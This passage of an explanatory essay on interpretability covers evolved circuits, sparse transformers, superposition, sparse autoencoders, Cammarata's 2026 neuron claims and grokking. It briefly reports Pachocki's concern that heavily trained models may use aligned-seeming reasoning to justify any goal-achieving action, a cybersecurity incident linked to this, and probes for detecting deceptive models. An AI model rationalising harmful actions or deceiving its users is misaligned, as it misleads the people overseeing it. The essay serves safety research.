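Here $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of bursts at the two frequencies. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are nearly equal, and ensure that a circuit that just copies its input scores zero. To make the next generation, the program kept the best string and produced the other 49 by combining and mutating strings, choosing high scorers more often. Like a neural network's loss, the score measures only the result, not how the circuit achieves it.

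The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly.

Thompson then had to find out what he had made. Only about half of the cells had any connected path to the output. He looked for the largest set of cells he could hold at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour, which left 32 that mattered. Some of these 32 had no path to the output. One of them sent its result to no other cell, yet the circuit worked much worse when he held that result constant. He suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

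The circuit depended on its physical surroundings in other ways too. It worked across the 10-degree temperature range the chip had experienced during the run, but made occasional errors when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

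Thompson explains why no engineer would have produced this circuit. Engineers divide a system into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how the parts interact, then repeat this at higher levels. They could not finish a design without these restrictions. His procedure didn't need the restrictions because it only had to try circuits and measure the results. If he is right, designed systems are easier to understand mainly because designers had to keep them simple enough to design.

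Nobody planned the internal structure of a neural network or of Thompson's circuit, but the network is much easier to study in one way. Thompson's wiring diagram left out physical effects that turned out to matter. A neural network runs on ordinary digital hardware, which engineers have built to suppress such effects, so its weights, activations and code include almost everything that determines its output.

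### What the builders of a trained network know

The builders of a language model make many more decisions than Thompson did, and they can infer something about the result from each one. The architecture fixes how many layers of calculation each token passes through and how much text the model can take in at once, so they can rule out any procedure that needs more. They know from the training objective what kind of behaviour training favoured. They also have the data, although nobody has read it all. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 23,000 years to read a trillion words. Because they have every weight, they can calculate the model's response to any input they try.

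None of this shows them what procedure the weights carry out. Suppose a model reliably answers 85 when a user asks for 47 plus 38. It may carry digits as a schoolchild does, recall sums from training, or combine a rough estimate with a separate rule for the last digit. Any of these methods could lower the loss on the training sums. But they would fail on different new sums, so the builders can't tell from the model's past success where it will go wrong.

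Developers accepted this ignorance because learned systems worked better. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), reviewed 70 years of AI research in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped at first but later held them back, and that search and learning, general methods that can use ever more computing power, eventually worked better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

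Deep Blue fits this history only partly, since it combined massive search with a lot of knowledge from chess books. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, fits it better. It still searched, but it replaced the hand-written evaluation function with a neural network that learned through self-play. Deep Blue's designers could read their evaluation function term by term, while AlphaZero's designers had a list of weights.

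Sutton generalized from fields where data or simulated practice was plentiful, and his lesson concerns performance, not safety or understanding. But if it holds, a company that insists on designing mechanisms it understands will probably lose to competitors that don't.

### Pachocki's argument from different origins

OpenAI made a similar bet. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that the company became convinced around 2017 that computing power drives progress. It sought far more computing power than it had planned to use, and increasingly focused its research on a few methods that improve with scale. He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way.

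He compares studying the finished systems to neuroscience. Researchers can learn about small mechanisms inside them, but the overall action "evades a description we can fully understand", and results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. The essay includes no measurements, so the reason to believe him is that he sees a leading company's unpublished results.

Pachocki's main worry is that a system with non-human origins may not extend what it has learned to new situations as a person would. Two systems can agree on every case in training and still follow different rules. When a child learns not to lie to her parents, adults expect her to understand roughly what this means for lying to a teacher, because they once learned the same lesson with the same kind of mind. They don't have this reason to expect the same of a machine. Pachocki says the field lacks a satisfactory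 theory of generalization, and he thinks it is unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI.

Pachocki describes two ways developers now try to instil values in a model, each with a weakness. In one, an evaluator, usually another AI, judges the model's actions against written principles and rewards it accordingly. This can work very well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covered. The other draws on what the model learned in pretraining, for example by steering it towards the well-behaved part of the data. Pachocki thinks this can break down if developers then train the model hard on very difficult objectives, because the model may learn to use thoughts that seem aligned to justify whatever achieves the goal. He says recent cybersecurity incidents with another company's model probably included an example of this.

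The second method complicates the argument from origins. Repeatedly making small adjustments to weights is nothing like growing up, but the model learns mostly from human writing, including many examples of people applying principles to awkward cases. So its origins are partly human. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the human way of generalizing the model learns from the text, and how much of that survives later training.

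### Building the concepts in

If ordinary training ignores the restrictions that make designs readable, builders can try to put some of them back. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues did this in 2020 with concept bottleneck models, which work in two stages:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

In one example, $x$ is an X-ray of a knee. The first network, $g$, turns it into scores $\hat{c}$ for concepts that doctors use, such as bone spurs. The second stage, $f$, estimates the severity of arthritis, $\hat{y}$, from those scores alone. A doctor who notices that $g$ has missed a bone spur can correct the score and see how the estimate changes. On X-rays and on photographs of birds, these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

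People have to label the concepts in the training data, so they need to know beforehand which ones matter. The network $g$ is also as hard to understand as any other. Later researchers found that if builders train both stages together, the scores can carry extra information. The difference between 0.71 and 0.73 for "bone spur" might encode something about the X-ray unrelated to bone spurs. The approach suits tasks for which experts already agree on a list of concepts, but nobody has such a list for predicting the next word of any text.

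### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections and let training determine the concepts. Working at OpenAI, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on Python code. After each update, they kept only the weights furthest from zero in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, and in the sparsest models only about 1 in 1,000 ended up nonzero. With so few connections per unit, the network is less able to spread a concept across many units.

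The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out one computation. They pruned the model by freezing as many parts as they could at their average activation while the rest still did the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

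The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, then uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the text so far. In simplified numbers, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 100 tokens give only 0.02. The model closes with two brackets if the average passes a threshold. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also got it to add an incorrect second bracket by putting unmatched brackets in a comment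 before the list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists.

These successful predictions are much better evidence of understanding than a tidy diagram, because they were about the complete model and inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. The researchers needed about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied closely. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other things.

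### When a readable circuit is wrong

A small, readable circuit can misrepresent the model it came from. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding about smaller circuits. He then tested the pruning procedure on a nonsense task: continue a sentence about a boy with "is" and one about a girl with "when". The procedure found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this more than 95% of the time, although nothing in the stories would have taught the model to do it.

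In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two people named in a sentence. Drori pruned the model using only sentences that named one male and one female. A circuit could get these right by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The complete model got 81% of sentences right when both people had the same gender, so it must usually have matched the first person. Many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of the same-gender sentences wrong.

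Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. He also switched parts off by setting them to zero. He thinks setting them to their average values, as Gao's team did, might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 parts for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she".

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this kind of pruning by examining one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, find where in a text the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing those places. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies. If the loss is $L_0$ for the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ without the weight and $L_f$ with the weight restored according to rule $f$, then

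$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

A recovery of 1 means that the rule accounts for the weight's whole effect. To pass, a rule must have a recovery of at least 0.75 and cover no more than half of the text, and restoring the weight everywhere else must recover no more than 0.25. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the rule that it matters at the words "import" and "from" accounted for its whole effect.

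When the researchers repeated the test on fresh text, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's model and 9.6% from one of Drori's passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% from two dense models. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. They also refer only to nearby tokens and cannot express an idea such as "these words refer to a person", so some of the weights that failed may have roles people could understand.

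### The cost of sparse models

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making a model sparser without changing its size also makes it worse at predicting text. Making it larger can improve both its ability and its interpretability, but the team has struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and do not expect to train a leading model this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a team member writes of the method's "terrible cost" and says they put up with the downside of having to train a special model because the circuits are so clean.

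The team has therefore tried connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one. They leave the dense model unchanged and train the sparse model along with a set of "bridges", which translate each model's activations into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's representation of a double quotation mark into that of a single one and carried the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also uses sparsity to look for circuits, by decomposing a model's weights. Other researchers train a second network of a different kind, such as a sparse autoencoder, to sort a dense model's activations into concepts.

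## Can the concepts inside a trained network be picked out one by one?

The obvious way to look for concepts in a network is to pick one neuron, feed the network thousands of inputs, and see which ones make the neuron fire. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published the results of doing this with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Many of its neurons detected something recognizable, such as curves at a particular angle or dogs' heads. But one neuron in a later layer, which they labelled 4e:55, responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to a description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

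They called such a neuron polysemantic, meaning it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. When 4e:55 fires, an observer can't tell whether the photograph contains a cat or a car. If most neurons behave like this, a list of neurons can't serve as a list of the network's concepts, and researchers need another way to find those concepts.

### Five concepts in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by overlapping them. A feature here is a representation of one property, such as "dog", and is often a direction in the space of activations. Researchers at Anthropic and Harvard worked out the idea in 2022 using networks small enough to draw.

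Suppose that a layer has two neurons, so that we can plot its activations as a point on a sheet of paper. Only two directions on the paper can be at right angles, so only two features fit without overlapping. But five can share the paper if they point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. To read off how active a feature is, the next layer measures how far the point lies along that feature's direction. Neighbouring features then interfere with each other by cos 72° = 0.31, and features two corners apart interfere by cos 144° = −0.81. With every active feature at a strength of 1, the readings are:

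| Active features | Reading for 1 | for 2 | for 3 | for 4 | for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, the next layer can clean up the readings by subtracting 0.31 from each and replacing negative results with zero. That leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and nothing for the rest. But the same step fails when features 1 and 3 are active together, because it removes both and leaves 0.31 for feature 2, which wasn't active.

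The arrangement therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each of the five is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on about one input in 1,000. If each is active half the time, that rises to 81% of inputs. The researchers' small networks followed this pattern. When the features were always active, the networks represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When the features were rare enough, the networks represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

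Larger layers have room for many more features. Two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space typically interfere by only about 0.03, so a network could hold many thousands of features with little interference between any two.

Superposition would explain the cat and car neuron. Each neuron is one axis of the sheet of paper. Features 1, 2 and 5 all have positive values on the horizontal axis, so that neuron responds to all three, even though they need not have anything in common. Features that share neurons should even tend to be unrelated, because unrelated features, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars, seldom appear in the same photograph.

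A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the Alignment Forum, describes three other ways polysemantic neurons could arise. In the simplest, two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the axes of two neurons. Each neuron responds equally strongly to both features, but this isn't superposition because the features don't overlap and there are no more features than neurons.

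### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, researchers have to find the directions before they can say what any of them represents. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train to do this. It takes the model's activations at one point in the calculation, a list of numbers $x$, and turns them into a much longer list of feature strengths, $f$. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from those strengths:

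$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Df$$

ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the table $D$, called the dictionary, is the direction of one feature, so $Df$ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to reduce

$$L = \lVert x - Df \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers also hold the columns of $D$ to a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking $f$ and enlarging $D$.

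The pentagon shows why the penalty matters. When only feature 1 is active, the autoencoder can rebuild the point exactly by giving that feature a strength of 1. It can also rebuild the point exactly by giving the neighbouring features, 2 and 5, a strength of 1.62 each, for a total of 3.24. Both solutions have no error, so the penalty selects the one with the lower total, which uses only feature 1. This is the right answer only because one feature really was active. If a network normally used many features at once, the same penalty would select a description that was simple but wrong.

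In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of their dictionaries had 4,096 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences.

To label a feature, a researcher reads passages where it is strongly active, and ideally some where it is only weakly active, and writes a description that fits them. The description then has to predict how active the feature will be on new text. In the Anthropic study, a human rater scored neurons and features on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

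A good label describes when a feature is active, but the model might not use that feature. Researchers test this with a causal intervention. They raise or lower the feature's strength, put the altered activations back into the model, and measure how the output changes. In 2024, a team at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. The feature was active for mentions of the bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude's replies included the claim that it was the bridge.

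Such a strong push takes a model into states it would never reach by itself, so the experiment provides little evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths. It does show that the direction affects what Claude writes about the bridge, which labeling the feature could not show.

### What sparse autoencoders missed

These results raised hopes of a complete map of a model's concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how those hopes faded in 2024 and 2025. For example, when researchers looked more closely at a feature that seemed to mean "God", they found that such a feature might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Different teams that mapped the same model also got different results.

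Some disagreement was to be expected, because the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. Using a small dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. They found several more specific base64 features when they used a larger dictionary. Both dictionaries can be accurate, just as a map of countries and a map of provinces can be. But nobody can count a model's concepts without first choosing how finely to divide them.

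The autoencoders also never reconstruct the activations exactly, and what they leave out includes information the model needs. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructed ones, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Rare concepts were especially likely to be missing. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Anthropic's largest autoencoder for it, with 34 million features, had a feature for only about 60% of them.

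In 2025, researchers at the University of Bristol reported a control experiment in which they trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random, untrained weights and compared the features with those from trained models. The standard automatic scores for how well labels fit the features were similar. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a high score alone can't show that a feature reflects something the network learned. One explanation is that text has a lot of structure before it enters a network (the same word always starts as the same list of numbers, for instance) and that random arithmetic preserves much of it. Some features in the trained models clearly came from learned computation, but the scores did not reliably identify them.

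In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether sparse autoencoder features were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared detectors built from these features with a linear probe, which is about the simplest method available. To make a probe, a researcher collects activations from harmful and harmless requests and finds the direction that best separates the two groups. The probe did better, and its advantage was clear on kinds of request that differed from the training examples. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

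Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on language models, lists similar complaints in *Methodological disaster zone*. They include the criticism that training a sparse autoencoder is more art than science, and the result that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, which tests methods for detecting concepts and using them to steer models.

These comparisons slightly understate the value of sparse autoencoders, which can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. To train a probe, someone must choose a concept in advance and supply labelled examples of it. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users has already chosen what to look for, and probes have worked better for that purpose.

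### The cat and car neuron, six years later

Researchers put up with these problems because they believed that individual neurons were hopeless to interpret. On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, one of the people most responsible for that belief, gave it up in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and others misread the evidence for superposition, and that most neurons make sense as they are. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

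Cammarata had looked at the grid of images for 4e:55 hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might all show. He saw almost at once that it was a V shape, he says in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi. A cat's face narrows from the ears to the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point.

Other images fit this reading. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* mentions V-shaped flames and fox faces, and Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes reduce the neuron's activity. It doesn't fire for a snail's shell or a Dobermann's face, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

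The neuron's response to the pool table is better evidence for the V-shape explanation than its response to the cat. People can find something in common between any two objects, so an explanation invented afterwards proves little until it predicts new cases. A neuron that just combined "cat" with "car" would not be expected to respond to a pool table. But the original description also included cat legs, which a V shape covers less obviously.

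The V shape may also be only part of the explanation. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron detects only V shapes. Researchers could check this by showing the network a cat's face and a plain V of the same size and angle. If the cat produces a much stronger response, the neuron is sensitive to something else about cats as well.

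Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. When he can't understand a neuron, he tries to describe it without listing nouns. A list like "cats and cars" makes the neuron look arbitrary. It also has no obvious place for a shape, so researchers who were looking for objects could easily miss one.

Cammarata also rejects the other main evidence from 2020, a circuit in which a car detector seemed to feed into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. He and Olah had concluded that the network was storing "car" among the dog neurons so that a later layer could recover it. He now says that no later layer reads that combination. Overlapping features count as stored only if a later layer can read each of them back, as the next layer can with the five features in the pentagon. As far as he knows, nobody has published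 a second circuit of the right shape.

The small networks of 2022 still show that superposition can happen, which is compatible with his claim that it explains little of what researchers have seen in real networks.

### Neurons that branch

Cammarata's own explanation, which he calls recursive generalization, is that as training goes on, a neuron that detects one thing starts to respond to something related, then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then also came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find it responding to two seemingly unrelated texts, and might well mistake this for superposition.

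The two hypotheses differ on which things should share a neuron. Under superposition, these things rarely occur together and can otherwise be unrelated. Under recursive generalization, a chain of resemblances should connect them, and researchers should be able to watch the chain grow by comparing copies of the network saved during training. Cammarata did this by retraining InceptionV1 with its original design and following the least legible neurons he could find. He reports that they began responding to things related to what they already responded to, rather than to random new topics.

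He found another example in a leading language model. One neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on some base64-encoded web addresses and some Bengali text, and he thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr", and a translation of the Bengali suggested a link to "pr" too.

The example shows how much effort an explanation can take. It also shows why critics might be suspicious, since a determined person can probably find a chain of resemblances between any two things. To rule this out, someone would have to give the same people randomly mixed sets of texts along with the real ones, without telling them which were which, and count how often they found a unifying idea in the random sets. This would be the counterpart of training a sparse autoencoder on a network with random weights.

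Recursive generalization also explains polysemantic neurons without getting rid of them. An engineer who knows the history of the "iy" neuron can see why it responds to "do it yourself", but when monitoring a running model, the engineer sees only that the neuron is active and still has to work out which of its meanings applies. Switching the neuron off would affect all of its meanings. Cammarata replies that such a neuron has a few grouped meanings, and that the grouping probably causes the network no trouble because the meanings are similar in the ways that matter for its calculations. If he is right, people are separating "iy" and "do it yourself" where the network handles them as variations on one theme.

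### A cleaner InceptionV1

Cammarata tested his view most directly by changing the network. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He blames flaws in the architecture and says weak tools made the problem look worse. He updated InceptionV1 with design changes that engineers have introduced since 2014 to help deeper layers learn better, and kept its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret, and that the earlier layers are broadly legible too.

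Cammarata then trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition implies that smaller networks, with less room, should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Cammarata reports that their neurons covered broader concepts instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one would have separate neurons for particular kinds. This counts heavily against superposition as an account of InceptionV1, because the result matches what the competing hypothesis predicts and not what superposition predicts.

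Changing a network's architecture can make its neurons easier to interpret. In 2022, Anthropic replaced the simple rule that each neuron in a language model applies with one it called SoLU. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, this raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what the neuron does from 35% to 60%, and the model performed as well as before. But the change may have hidden other features and made them harder to find, so a layer full of neurons that people can interpret could still be using combinations of neurons that nobody has looked at.

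Concepts are also easier to separate cleanly in InceptionV1 than in a language model, because InceptionV1 was trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, whereas a language model has to deal with anything people write about.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He says he and his colleagues found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

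A pole is one end of a neuron's output range. In InceptionV1 a neuron's output is never negative, but in Qwen3 it can be positive or negative, and the two ends may respond to different things. A neuron that responds to one clear thing at each end would count as two successes, although a researcher in 2020 would have called it polysemantic. If 90% of poles are clear and the two ends of a neuron are independent, both ends would be clear in about 81% of neurons.

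Much then depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes, for example, a neuron that tracks a feeling of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. He says that neurons for feelings and social cues like this are among the most common. The description is specific and easy to understand, although probably no language has a word for it. It would have been hard to guess in advance, and someone who had only the words "shopping" and "pride" might have recorded two jobs.

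Weak activations make it harder to count the neurons that have only one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata found that some of its apparently unrelated activity was a sign that the word "boat" was about to come next. His tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. He warns that the share of neurons with one job changes with the cut-off for weak activations, and says he included an overall number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

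Many reports have compared the 90% with a 2023 figure of 1.7%, which came from a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The 1.7% came from a much stricter test. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation, then used only that explanation to estimate the neuron's activity at each word of other passages. To pass, the explanation had to account for roughly half of the variation in the neuron's activity, and about 5,200 of the model's 307,200 neurons passed. A neuron with a single clear function would fail if GPT-4 described it badly, or if it also had many weak activations that the explanation did not mention.

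| Network | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's language model before SoLU, 2022 | Neurons for which a person quickly found a clear hypothesis | 35% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons whose written explanation predicted their activity well | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

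The third row comes from the Hindustan Times, which reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. It is the most useful figure for the comparison because the network had not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to about 70% must come entirely from better tools and a more generous standard. Only the remaining rise to 90% could be due to modern networks being cleaner, and some of that may come from the change from neurons to poles. With 500 neurons, chance could move the 70% by about four points either way, which is small compared with the effect of choosing what counts as one meaning.

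The 90% is still meaningful. In 2023, Anthropic's rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the median neuron in a small model, so it is real progress if people can now name the main function of most neurons in a large one. Neurons also have an advantage over the features of a sparse autoencoder, because the network computes with them directly and there is no reconstruction error. But the two standards are too different to conclude that interpretability has improved fifty-fold.

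### What other researchers made of it

Some people at OpenAI were very enthusiastic about the essay. Mowshowitz quotes one, who posts under the name roon and thinks it may prove to be a major moment in scientific history. Another, Dean Ball, was nearly as enthusiastic, but was more careful in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he allows that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the finding and wrong about what it means. OpenAI also had a business interest in the subject. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the company had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

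Evžen Wybitul, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that outsiders were treating the essay like the second coming of Christ, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were saying it was fine. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded with a parable that IBTimes UK describes as the sharpest scepticism of all. Mowshowitz thinks Yudkowsky became only slightly less pessimistic about AI. Mowshowitz himself considers the work solid but thinks its supporters have overstated it in places.

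Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that another critic, Potts, regards the essay as little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems any easier. This was harsh but defensible for language models on the evidence in October, since Cammarata had promised the technical results for a companion paper. It is less fair to the work on InceptionV1, for which he trained new networks and put the result online for anyone to browse.

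Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. He thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. It is unclear how anyone could measure such a percentage, but it does not necessarily conflict with Cammarata's 90%. Someone could know the main subject of nearly every neuron and still be able to explain almost none of what the model does, just as someone could know the job title of everyone in a large company and be unable to explain why it had bought a competitor.

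Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has made the most specific objections. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

Nanda also doubts that labels for single neurons can ever guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately silly example reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Such combinations are a real difficulty because Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of this kind, which make more than a trillion pairs, and the network can also use larger combinations.

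Its design even makes some overlap unavoidable. Each layer has 25,600 neurons, which all add their results to a shared list of only 5,120 numbers that carries information from one layer to the next. At most 5,120 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another. So the list could be in superposition even if each neuron had only one function. Some of the neurons' outputs would have to overlap there, and later layers would have to separate them.

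Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. His most hopeful claim is that studying a network's own parts might be most of what researchers need, though he calls this highly speculative. He expects the work to get easier, because each neuron researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He would rather map the whole network than search it for "deception", since he suspects that deceptive behaviour is made of smaller parts that people have no ready names for. To find those parts, researchers would have to follow the connections from one neuron to the next, which Nanda says a full understanding also requires.

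## Can the procedures a network has learned be reconstructed?

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to do a kind of clock arithmetic. The network was small enough for them to follow its connections, and they worked out the procedure it had learned.

### Addition as rotation

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1. Nanda's team used 113 instead of 12, so 100 plus 20 gives 7. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and nothing in its input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

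The network learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them by rotating. In a simpler example with a modulus of 7, the numbers 0 to 6 sit one seventh of a turn apart, so 5 is at five sevenths of a turn and 4 is at four sevenths. Adding these gives one full turn plus two sevenths, which is the position of 2. This is the correct answer because 5 plus 4 is 9, which is 2 more than 7.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the circle. It combines two angles $x$ and $y$ using identities from school trigonometry:

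$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

For 5 and 4, the first line gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°. The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by how well it matches the combined angle:

$$\text{score}_k(c) = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{7}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the frequency, the number of times the numbers wind around the circle before they return to the start. With $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, the scores are:

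| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| $k = 3$ | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The right answer scores 1 at every frequency. A wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at the others, so adding the rows gives 2 by far the highest total. Using several frequencies matters more when the modulus is larger. With a modulus of 113 and only one frequency, some wrong answer would always score 0.998. The network used five of the 56 distinct frequencies available: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

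### How the researchers checked the account

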